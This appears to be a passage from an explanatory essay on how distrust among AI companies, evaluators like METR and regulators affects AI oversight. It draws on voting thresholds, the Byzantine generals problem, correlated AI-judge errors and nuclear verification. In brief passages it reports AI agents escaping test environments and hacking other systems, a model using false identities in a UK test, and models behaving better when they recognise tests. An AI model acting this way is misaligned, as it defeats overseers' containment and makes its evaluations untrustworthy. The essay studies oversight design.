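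Competitors can also cooperate through a third party. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment of the risks of misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. Each company could give METR information without sharing it with the other three.

If a company dismissed a competitor's true warning, it might train and use a model with a fault that the competitor had already found. The competitor would have accepted the bad publicity for nothing and would have less reason to publish its next discovery.

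### Companies and outside evaluators

Governments and the public mostly cannot inspect unreleased models, so they rely on evaluators such as METR, and METR relies on the companies for access. The evaluator has to trust that it has seen the evidence that matters, and governments and the public have to trust that it would tell them if it had not.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. The three METR researchers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its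 methods would detect a higher risk. Anyone who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not know that the main reason for agreeing will no longer hold once models become more capable.

METR had worked from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, which contained examples missing from the public version. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had sound reasons for withholding them, but some distrust of the public version was still justified, because a regulator who read only that version would have trusted the monitoring too much.

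Anthropic then gave METR wider access, supplying extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research had been low for the models of 15 July, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On the same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk.

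METR had better access for the November assessment than for the October review, and as a result readers can check less of it. The October review used a single document, and Anthropic redacted none of the review. The November assessment used much more evidence that outsiders cannot see. METR had the right to reveal when its findings depended on redacted material, so readers at least know roughly what is missing. But much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

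Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Distrust between companies therefore also makes it harder for governments to trust evaluators, because competitors can read anything an evaluator publishes for a regulator.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) responds to a proposal by Amodei to embed outside evaluators in AI companies. Gyges doubts that METR can fill this role, arguing that it is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

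METR's record is some evidence that these ties have not silenced it. Besides the criticisms in October, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The record does not resolve the point about authority, because Anthropic could have vetoed the October review. It did not, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication, but reviewers who know about a veto may soften a criticism without being asked.

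An evaluator's closeness to a company should also affect trust in the evaluator's alarms differently from trust in its reassurances. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 10% of models are dangerous, and that one evaluator is independent while another hesitates to criticise the company.

| | Independent evaluator | Friendly evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm if the model is dangerous | 90% | 50% |
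| Chance of an alarm if the model is safe | 10% | 2% |
| Probability of danger after an alarm | 50% | 74% |
| Probability of danger after no alarm | 1% | 5% |

A friendly evaluator would rarely raise an alarm without a strong reason, so its alarms deserve more weight than a neutral evaluator's and its silence deserves less. A government that agreed with Gyges should therefore discount METR's reassurances about Anthropic but take its criticisms of the company especially seriously. Distrust would become harmful if the government dismissed both. The same question of how to weigh an evaluator's findings will arise with the outside auditors that six companies have promised the White House they will hire by the end of 2026.

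### Companies and European regulators

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Some lawyers argue that the law doesn't cover such testing because of an exemption for research. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations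 as soon as that month.

The Commission's caution is justified because Anthropic's first search missed one of its own incidents, and a company cannot disclose an incident it doesn't know about. AI agents caused the incidents, but there is no evidence that they did so to set the Commission against the companies.

The investigations could still make companies less willing to disclose incidents. Suppose a company thinks there is a 20% chance that the Commission will discover a hidden incident and fine it 3% of its turnover. The expected cost of hiding the incident is 0.6% of turnover. If an investigation after voluntary disclosure would cost the company more than that, a company that cares only about money will keep quiet. Real companies also have to consider their reputations and employees who may talk, so the 0.6% figure understates the risk of hiding an incident.

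The European Commission and AI companies would both lose by dismissing a true warning. If the Commission dismissed a company's report of a new fault as an attempt to look cooperative, it might leave a dangerous model on sale across the EU. A company that assumed the Commission's questions were meant to find grounds for a fine might send them to its lawyers rather than its engineers.

### Warnings that could also serve the sender

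Officials sometimes see a safety warning as a bid for commercial advantage. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay arguing that people were right to fear powerful AI systems that nobody fully understood. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, replied on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company shapes regulations to suit itself. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he believed was hurting start-ups.

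A large company can usually bear the cost of new rules more easily than a start-up can, so Sacks had reason to ask who would benefit. If Anthropic would have issued the same warning whether or not it was true, the warning gave him little reason to believe it. But a motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false. Hubinger's later statement that Anthropic, his employer, had no plan for aligning superintelligence is harder to explain as commercial strategy, because it did not make the company look good.

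An official convinced that Anthropic was scaring people for profit could still read Hubinger's statement as another attempt to do so. No warning from the company could then persuade that official, just as nothing the defector Yuriy Nosenko said could clear him of Angleton's suspicions. An official can avoid this by deciding in advance what evidence would show that a warning was genuine.

States that see one another as rivals have even more reason to suspect a warning, and usually less chance to inspect the evidence. If the US government told China that a new training method was dangerous, Chinese officials would have to consider whether the US wanted them to stop while American companies carried on. That suspicion would be reasonable, though dismissing the warning could still be a mistake.

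The cryptographic findings could put other governments in this position. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Officials outside the United States have to take much of this on trust from two American companies that had informed their own government. The NSA both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones, so these officials could read its request for a pause as caution or as an attempt to keep a useful secret.

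In 2013 the US standards agency NIST advised people to stop using a random number generator it had approved, after press reports that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. That precedent justifies distrust, but distrust could still do harm if it led a government to ignore a true warning to replace vulnerable encryption, leaving its citizens' data exposed. No government is known to have done this with the recent findings.

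In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Publishing the details would let foreign experts test the claims without having to trust the companies or the NSA, but it would also show attackers where to look.

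## Voting rules, vetoes and overlapping overseers

Companies, evaluators and governments will probably always distrust one another to some degree. The harm this does depends partly on the *stopping threshold*, the number of overseers who must agree before anyone can pause or restrict a system.

### What distrust costs under different thresholds

Suppose five reviewers examine every AI system a company builds. Each catches 80% of faulty systems and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, and their mistakes are independent. If pausing a system takes three votes, the group stops 94% of the faulty systems and less than 1% of the sound ones, better on both counts than any single reviewer.

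Then the company's managers stop believing two of the reviewers and ignore their votes, but a pause still requires three votes. The other three reviewers must now all flag the same fault, which happens only 51% of the time. If any one of those three could pause a system alone, they would catch 99% of faults, but they would also pause 27% of sound systems.

| Stopping threshold | Faulty systems stopped, all five believed | Sound systems stopped, all five believed | Faulty systems stopped, three believed | Sound systems stopped, three believed |
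|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 99.97% | 41% | 99% | 27% |
| 2 votes | 99% | 8% | 90% | 3% |
| 3 votes | 94% | 0.9% | 51% | 0.1% |
| 4 votes | 74% | 0.05% | None | None |

The best threshold depends on how many reviewers the company expects managers to distrust. If 100 of 1,000 systems are faulty and managers believe all five reviewers, lowering the threshold from three votes to two prevents about 5 missed faults and causes about 66 more needless pauses. That is worthwhile only if a missed fault does at least 13 times as much harm as a needless pause. If managers believe only three reviewers, the same change prevents 38 missed faults and causes 24 more needless pauses, so it is worthwhile even if both mistakes are equally harmful.

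If pausing a system requires votes from *k* of *n* reviewers, any *k* of them can force a pause and any *n* − *k* + 1 can prevent one. When the rule is three votes out of five, someone who wants to keep a faulty system running has to discredit three reviewers. When one vote is enough, they have to discredit all five, but a single dishonest reviewer could then stop a sound system.

### Cheap, short pauses

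A company can use a low threshold if false alarms do it little harm. With three trusted reviewers and a one-vote rule, the company in the example needlessly pauses 244 of every 1,000 systems it builds. It would lose about 14,600 days of use if each pause lasted two months, but only about 490 if each lasted two days.

The company could therefore let any one reviewer order a two-day pause but require two votes to extend it. Managers could also act on weaker evidence. In the earlier example of the distrusted reviewer, if a missed fault did nine times as much harm as a short pause, it would make sense for managers to pause when that reviewer raised a flag, even if they barely trusted the reviewer.

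The two days are wasted unless somebody uses them to examine the fault. If the other reviewers spend the time arguing about their colleague's motives, the system will restart with the fault still there. They need to look at the original evidence themselves or have an independent auditor do it.

A reviewer who wanted to block a product could order one pause after another. The company could limit how many pauses each reviewer may order in a year, but it should be careful about punishing false alarms. Out of every 1,000 systems, an honest reviewer in the example flags 80 faulty ones and 90 sound ones, so more than half of that reviewer's alarms are false.

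Even a short pause can be disruptive. A hospital that relies on an AI system to schedule operations cannot switch it off for two days unless an older system or enough staff can take over. The hospital would have to arrange this backup before anyone raised an alarm.

### The Byzantine generals problem

Voting works only if everyone counts the same votes. A dishonest party can prevent this by telling different people different things, leaving honest people with conflicting accounts of what the group decided.

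Computer scientists met this problem in machines whose faulty parts send conflicting information to the other parts. Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), described it as a story about an army camped around an enemy city. Its generals communicate only by messenger, and some of them may be traitors. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, his lieutenants. A solution must meet two conditions:

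1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sent.

A commander and two lieutenants cannot guarantee both that loyal lieutenants act alike and that they obey a loyal commander if one of the three may be a traitor. Suppose the first lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the second reports that the commander told him to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. He must attack, because the commander may be loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who received an order to retreat must retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

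An evaluator could be in the first lieutenant's position. A company tells it that a model has a serious fault, while a regulator says the company reported no fault. The evaluator cannot tell from these messages alone whether the company or the regulator is lying.

Four generals can cope with one traitor:

1. The commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants.
2. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received.
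3. Each lieutenant obeys the order that appears most often among the three he now knows of. If there is no majority, he retreats.

If one lieutenant is the traitor, the two loyal ones each have two true reports and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same list of orders, so they make the same choice.

In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* liars. An army with two traitors therefore needs seven generals. If six were enough, three generals could cope with one traitor by each playing the part of two of the six, because the traitor would control only two parts. But three generals cannot cope with one traitor. Lamport and colleagues gave a method that takes 9 messages for four generals and 156 for seven. They also proved that agreeing approximately, for example to attack within ten minutes of one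 another, is no easier than agreeing exactly.

Signed messages remove this limit. If nobody can forge or alter a loyal general's signed message and anyone can check the signature, three generals can cope with one traitor. If the commander sends conflicting orders to his two lieutenants, they can compare them, see his signature on both and know that he lied. The method works for any number of traitors. Similarly, if a company signed one incident report for a regulator and a contradictory one for an evaluator, the two would catch it as soon as they compared reports.

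Even with signatures, no method guarantees that two loyal lieutenants will obey the same order if they can communicate only through traitors. Two review teams would have the same problem if they knew of each other's findings only through a misaligned AI system's summaries.

### How institutions differ from the generals

The method depends on several assumptions that can fail when the generals are companies, evaluators and regulators.

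| Assumption | How it can fail among overseers |
|---|---|
| Every message arrives as the sender wrote it | A manager shelves a report, or a summary changes its meaning |
| The recipient knows who sent it | One sender uses several false identities, as Mythos 5 did in the UK test |
| The recipient can tell when a message is missing | An evaluator does not know that a company has left out some of its records |
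| Nobody can forge a signature | Signatures can protect files, but people also settle matters in meetings and phone calls |
| Loyal members follow the procedure exactly | Honest officials misread the rules or give in to a superior |
| At most *f* members are dishonest | Nobody knows how many are dishonest, and one compromised tool could affect many of them at once |

In the original problem, everyone also makes the same assumptions about who might fail. Cachin and Tackmann (2019), in *Asymmetric Distributed Trust*, extended the theory to groups in which each member chooses whom to trust. This is closer to AI oversight, where a regulator may trust an evaluator that a company does not. *Symmetry all the way down* (2026), which builds on later work of this kind, distinguishes members that correctly foresaw who would fail from those that did not. An honest regulator can therefore be a weak point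 if it relies on the wrong evaluator.

A group can agree and still be wrong. Lamport and colleagues note that if a faulty radar sends the same meaningless reading to every computer in a missile defence system, the computers will agree on that reading. A reviewer who honestly overlooks a fault still counts as loyal in their terms.

Overseers can avoid much of the problem if one of them can stop a system alone. The generals have to agree because they need a common plan, but a regulator with the power to withdraw a model can act without knowing what anyone else has decided.

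The generals also agree in advance to retreat if no order arrives. Overseers could similarly agree to pause a system if the required approvals have not arrived by a certain date. If the system instead kept running until everyone agreed to stop it, any confusion among the overseers would help a faulty system stay in use.

### Reviewers who share a blind spot

The calculation for the five reviewers assumed that they make mistakes independently. The Condorcet jury theorem, a 1785 result that people often cite in favour of large panels, makes the same assumption. It holds that if each voter is right more often than chance and votes independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and eventually almost certain to be right.

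A *correlated error* is a mistake that several overseers make because they share a source, a tool or an assumption. Suppose the five reviewers all use the same AI tool, which cannot detect 10% of faults, and each reviewer still catches 80% of faults. A one-vote rule would catch 90% of faults instead of 99.97%, and a three-vote rule would catch 89% instead of 94%. Changing the threshold or adding reviewers who use the same tool cannot raise the group's rate above 90%.

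Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of AI systems provides. Nine models from seven families answered questions about how pairs of sentences relate to each other. A panel's effective size is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. On the main set of 1,000 questions, *ρ* was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an enormous panel would be worth only about 2.6. Unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of similar accuracy. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%.

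The strongest AI models may be even more likely to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to choose the better of two responses. Ten judges built from small open-weight models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, were right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been.

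Other research also finds that AI systems tend to fail together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Researchers disagree about how much it helps to use models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially higher error correlations between models from the same company. Hossain and colleagues found that sharing a company made almost no difference for frontier models, with a correlation of 0.42 across companies and 0.40 among three Google models. The two studies used different models and measured correlation differently, so neither settles the question.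 A company should test its reviewers' tools before assuming that tools from different companies provide independent checks.

Adding weaker judges can make a panel more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the panel's effective size doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the accuracy of its majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three models from competing companies did better on their own, at 93.3%.

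All these experiments tested AI systems, not people who use them. A human reviewer will catch some of a tool's mistakes, so five people with the same tool should be more independent than five copies of the tool. The group would be even more independent if at least one person worked from the original records without the tool.

Aircraft engines that back one another up have also failed together. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a Boeing 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in 1982 after flying through volcanic ash. The industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. On a Lockheed L-1011, several engines failed because the same staff had serviced all three and left out the same seals. Airlines that fly twin-engine aircraft across wide oceans must now have different people do the same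 maintenance job on each engine. An AI company could likewise have different people prepare the evidence for each review team.

### Does adding overseers make a system safer?

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for overlap in a 1969 article. It opens with an aircraft making an emergency landing after something went wrong with its rudder. The pilot compensated by using other features of the aircraft. Landau argued that public agencies should have similar backups, which administrators remove when they cut every duplicate office to save money.

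Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes Landau's main argument, which draws on John von Neumann, that each extra backup adds a fixed cost but divides the remaining risk. If each reviewer misses 20% of faults, two independent reviewers both miss 4%, three miss 0.8% and four miss 0.16%. This arithmetic applies only when any one reviewer can act alone.

Scott Sagan, also a political scientist, challenged the case for backups in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), written when experts were calling for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He argued that extra guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons. The first is common-mode error, in which a single cause defeats several safeguards at once. An insider among the guards could be such a cause, and a larger force is more likely to include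 one. The second is shirking, because people make less effort when they expect others to cover for them. The third is overcompensation, in which people take greater risks because they feel protected.

In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) suggests that shirking partly explains the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. Someone had apparently installed its switches upside down, and reviews by more than 100 people missed the error. An AI product team might overcompensate by launching a model sooner because an outside evaluator will check it anyway.

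Shirking does much more damage under a high voting threshold. If each of the five reviewers relaxed and caught only 60% of faults, the group would still catch 99% under a one-vote rule, but only 68% under a three-vote rule, which is worse than one careful reviewer working alone.

Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, replied that Sagan's conclusion depends on assumed numbers. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. Bunn (2004) showed in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that the result changes completely if each new guard instead reduces the others' effectiveness by a constant proportion.

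| Number of guards | Force's effectiveness if each extra guard costs the others 15 points | If each extra guard costs the others 15% | If each extra guard costs the others 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considers the proportional model more plausible, since many sites have large guard forces that evidently do some good. With a larger force, a site can also require two people for any critical task, which makes a single traitor less dangerous. Guards who think they have a chance of winning are also less likely to run away.

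In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three mechanisms and found that common-mode errors could make a site less secure as it added guards. Shirking made this worse, but overcompensation alone did not make the site less secure. The simulation cannot settle the dispute, because it too depends on assumptions about how people behave.

Experiments on inspection suggest that shirking depends on how much people trust their partners. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* cites earlier studies in which people worked less hard when their partner performed well, and sometimes harder when their partner performed badly. A little distrust may therefore keep reviewers alert. If each reviewer had to submit a finding before seeing anyone else's, they could not rely on a trusted colleague's verdict instead of looking for themselves.

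Both sides can cite the Challenger disaster of 1986. Landau and Chisholm (1988) argue in *The arrogance of optimism* that NASA's pursuit of efficiency made the loss of the shuttle almost inevitable. Downer, drawing on the sociologist Diane Vaughan, points to overconfidence in a backup. NASA knew that the shuttle's rubber seals were unreliable but kept flying because each had a second seal behind it. The two explanations are compatible, since an organisation can cut some safeguards to save money and rely too heavily on those that remain.

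Bunn suggested measuring guards' performance in mock attacks. An AI company could run a similar test by giving groups of two, five and ten reviewers a system with known faults. If the group of ten found no more faults than the group of five, the company could assign five of the ten reviewers to a different kind of check.

### Ambition against ambition

Landau wanted overlapping offices so that one could succeed where another failed. An older argument holds that officials protect the public by competing with one another. In *Federalist No. 51* (1788), James Madison defended the proposed US Constitution by arguing that each branch of government would stop the others from exceeding their powers, writing that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". This works only if officials have both the legal power to resist the other branches and a personal motive to use it.

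Madison also wanted the members of each branch to depend as little as possible on the other branches for their pay. *Federalist 51* warns that if the legislature controlled judges' salaries, their independence in everything else would be in name only. By this standard, a testing team is not independent if the head of product sets its budget, and neither is an evaluator whose access a company can withdraw at any time.

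In De Bruin's research, the same kind of motive led rival armed forces to resist coups. Whether that motive protects the public depends on what the rivals can block.

Madison mainly feared that one branch would take too much power. Mutual vetoes are a good defence against that because they let each branch block the others. Vetoes would also help to stop a company from launching a dangerous AI system. Once the system is running, however, the danger is that overseers fail to stop it, and every veto over a pause makes that more likely.

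A company could reverse this by making permission temporary. A system might run for three months and then stop unless all its overseers agreed to renew its permission. Any one overseer could then stop the system by refusing, so this rule has the same drawback as a one-vote stopping rule. With the five reviewers in the example, 41% of sound systems would not be renewed at the first attempt, so the company would also need a quick way to re-examine them.

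Government agencies provide some examples of overlapping powers, but less proof that the overlap works. Government Executive's *When Interagency Conflict Is a Good Thing* (2018) describes research by Daniel Farber and Anne Joseph O'Connell, who argue that some kinds of conflict between agencies can prevent groupthink and make decisions more legitimate. Agencies with equal powers, such as the two that share responsibility for US food safety, also duplicate some of each other's work.

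Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011) attributes much of the overlap in American government to congressional committees protecting their own territory, so the fact that overlap is common does not show that anyone chose it for safety. The argument that overlap improves reliability also requires programmes to fail independently, as Doran's account of the legal debate makes clear. Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) notes that earlier research had ignored how agencies respond to one another, including by competing or leaving the work to others.

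A second regulator can enforce a stricter reading of a rule without first convincing the other, as happened when Boeing sought approval for the 747-400. American and European regulators had identically worded rules about keeping backup wiring apart, but the Europeans read the rule more strictly and made Boeing redesign the wiring late in the process. According to Downer, Boeing ended up with two versions of the aircraft, one for each regulator's standard. The stricter reading may or may not have made the aircraft safer.

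### When rivalry helps and when it blocks action

Rivalry is most useful when overseers have separate stakes, separate information and the power to act alone. If their stakes are separate, a head of product cannot secure everyone's silence with the same favour. Overseers who collect their own evidence are less likely to miss the same fault. The power to act alone matters most when overseers distrust one another, because they can then act on what they know without persuading a rival.

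Rivalry blocks action when overseers must decide together and some gain from another's failure. Adding a sixth reviewer to such a group will not help if it raises the number of votes needed for a pause to four. Giving the existing members more independent evidence and letting each order a short pause would be better.

The power to act alone also has limits. A regulator that can withdraw a model from its own market still cannot stop a company in another country from training the next one. And a voting rule cannot make two competing companies believe each other's promises to pause.

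Inside a company, it is easier to give one team enough power to act alone. If the testers whom the deployment team dismissed as alarmists had been able to pause the model for two days on their own, they would have needed that team's trust only to extend the pause.

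## Evidence and audits that distrustful parties can accept

An overseer who can check the evidence behind a warning has less need to trust the person who gave it. In the earlier example, managers thought a reviewer was equally likely to be honest or a self-serving rival. When that reviewer flagged a system, they put the chance of a fault at only 22%. Suppose they now have someone else test the system. This second test also catches 90% of faulty systems and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, and its mistakes are independent of the reviewer's.

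A faulty system is 18 times as likely as a sound one to fail this test (90% against 5%). By Bayes' rule, a failure multiplies the odds of a fault by 18:

(0.22 / 0.78) × 18 ≈ 5.1

Odds of 5.1 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 84%. The table shows how the result depends on the managers' trust in the reviewer.

| Trust in the reviewer | Chance of a fault after the flag | If the system fails the second test | If it passes |
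|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 97% | 17% |
| 90% | 50% | 95% | 10% |
| 50% | 22% | 84% | 3% |
| 0% | 10% | 67% | 1% |

Managers who pause any system that is more likely faulty than not would pause this one if it failed the second test, even if they thought the reviewer's flag worthless, and would leave it running if it passed, even if they trusted the reviewer completely. The result also changes how much they trust the reviewer. The flag had lowered their trust from 50% to 21%. A failed second test raises it to 55%, and a pass lowers it to 11%.

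The second test is less informative if it shares the first one's weaknesses. If it used the same tool and repeated every mistake, a second failure would show only that the reviewer had reported the first result honestly. The chance of a fault would then be 67%, the same as after a flag from a fully trusted reviewer.

A company may refuse to let outsiders repeat a test because doing so could reveal its trade secrets. Nuclear powers faced a harder version of this problem. Each wanted proof that an enemy was disarming but would not let that enemy study its own weapons.

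### Inspections between rival states

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* describes how each side checked the other. Each side's inspectors first counted the other's missiles, and for three years they could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year. They watched the other side blow up its missiles or cut them in half, and they monitored some missile factories. Each country also used satellites, which the other had promised not to obstruct. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The Federation of American Scientists counts 452 inspections by American teams and 270 visits by foreign teams to American sites.

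The right to inspect under the treaty ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The US director of national intelligence later explained that Russia had tested the missile beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and at shorter range from a mobile one. The treaty allowed each type of test on its own, so an observer who knew about only one would have seen nothing wrong. The two governments took the dispute to the treaty's commission for such questions but did not resolve it, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

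A later treaty, New START, also lost its inspections. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, the two countries made eighteen visits a year before the COVID-19 pandemic. NTI, a nuclear security organisation, says Russia refused to resume inspections and suspended the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. The United States responded by withholding its own data and refusing Russian inspections.

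Inspections let enemy governments verify disarmament without trusting each other's word, but only while both governments allowed them. An AI company could similarly cut off an evaluator during a dispute, when others most need the evidence. A contract that guarantees access for a fixed period would make this harder.

### Instruments that both sides can check

Inspectors can count missiles by looking at them, but they need radiation measurements to distinguish a real warhead from a dummy. Those measurements could reveal how the warhead works. From 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looked for a solution through the Trilateral Initiative. According to Shea's *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001), the three parties considered every possible measurement and concluded that each could give away secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

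They chose an *information barrier*, a sealed system that analyses secret measurements and displays only whether the object passed. A Russian laboratory in Sarov built one, called the AVNG, under a contract with American laboratories. Its lights showed whether a container held plutonium, whether it held more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether the proportion of the isotope plutonium-240 was low enough.

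The barrier protects the owner's secrets, but an inspector may suspect that the owner has rigged the lights. Shea considered this the IAEA's most difficult task. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, in *AVNG Authentication Features*, describe several measures that helped American observers trust the machine:

- American and Russian specialists wrote its specifications together.
- It had an open mode, which displayed the full data when operators measured plutonium that was not secret.
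- The computer that took the measurements received no information about which mode was in use, so it did the same calculations in both.
- The operators tested it on plutonium samples of known mass and composition, with seals to show that nobody had swapped them.
- The observers chose some of the measurements themselves.

At a demonstration in June 2009, the Americans could not enter the secure area, so they watched video recordings of the work. To check that the recordings were genuine, they phoned the operators with unexpected requests, such as to smile and wave. Each morning they also handed over an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's video. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues report in *AVNG System Demonstration* that every measurement produced the expected lights.

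The demonstration showed that two rivals could build an instrument together, but it did not show that they would use it. The Trilateral Initiative had ended in 2002, and VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* records that the countries never negotiated the agreements needed to put the initiative's methods into practice.

The AVNG's most useful feature was that its measuring computer could not detect when it was in open mode, and so could not behave better in that mode. AI evaluators would have trouble copying this, because a capable AI model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would, as AISI suspected of the newer models in its simulations.

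### The zero-knowledge warhead test

An information barrier still measures secrets and then has to hide them. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a method in *Nature* that avoids recording the secrets. It is a physical version of a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic procedure that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing anything else.

In an earlier conference paper, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain the idea with marbles. A host wants to prove that two bags contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number.

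1. The host prepares ten pairs of buckets. Both buckets in a pair contain the same large number of marbles, chosen at random.
2. The inspector picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match.
3. The host empties one bag into each bucket of the remaining pair.
4. The inspector counts the marbles in those two buckets. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number.

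The inspector never learns how many marbles were in the last two buckets at the start, so cannot work out how many came from the bags. A host with unequal bags could try to cheat by preparing one pair of buckets with the opposite difference. This would work only if the inspector left that pair until last, which has a 10% chance. The chance of cheating undetected through two rounds is 1%.

For warheads, neutron detectors take the place of buckets. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out the procedure roughly as follows:

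1. The inspector selects a reference warhead that is almost certainly genuine, for example by choosing a deployed missile and having the host remove its warhead.
2. The two sides agree on a total count, *N*, that every detector should show at the end.
3. In private, the host preloads a set of detectors for each warhead. If the reference warhead would add *R* counts to a detector, the host preloads it with *N* − *R*, producing something like a photographic negative.
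4. The inspector decides at random which set of detectors to use with which warhead.
5. A beam of neutrons passes through each warhead, adding to the counts.
6. If a warhead adds *W* counts to a detector, the final count is *N* + *W* − *R*. The inspector checks whether every detector shows about *N*.

Suppose *N* is 1,000 and the reference warhead would add 300 counts to one detector, so the host preloads 700. An identical warhead brings the total to 1,000, which is what the detector would show if there were no warhead. A fake that adds 400 counts brings it to 1,100. Chance typically moves the total by only about 32, so the extra 100 counts would stand out.

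The host could try to hide a fake by preparing a negative that matches it. But with one reference warhead and one fake, the inspector has a 50% chance of using that negative on the reference warhead, where it wouldn't match. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five. Cheating also risks revealing part of the design, because a mismatched negative doesn't cancel out the image on the detectors.

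Philippe and colleagues tested the idea on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes hidden under a cover. When the patterns matched, the detectors revealed nothing about them. The test clearly detected three of four altered patterns. The fourth had one aluminium cube in place of a steel one, and the result was suspicious enough that an inspector would want to repeat the test. The experiment used no nuclear material, so it supports the principle but does not prove that the method would work on a warhead.

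The method also applies only to warheads that a country presents for inspection. Glaser and Goldston treat the search for hidden ones as a separate problem.

### What rivals could verify about AI

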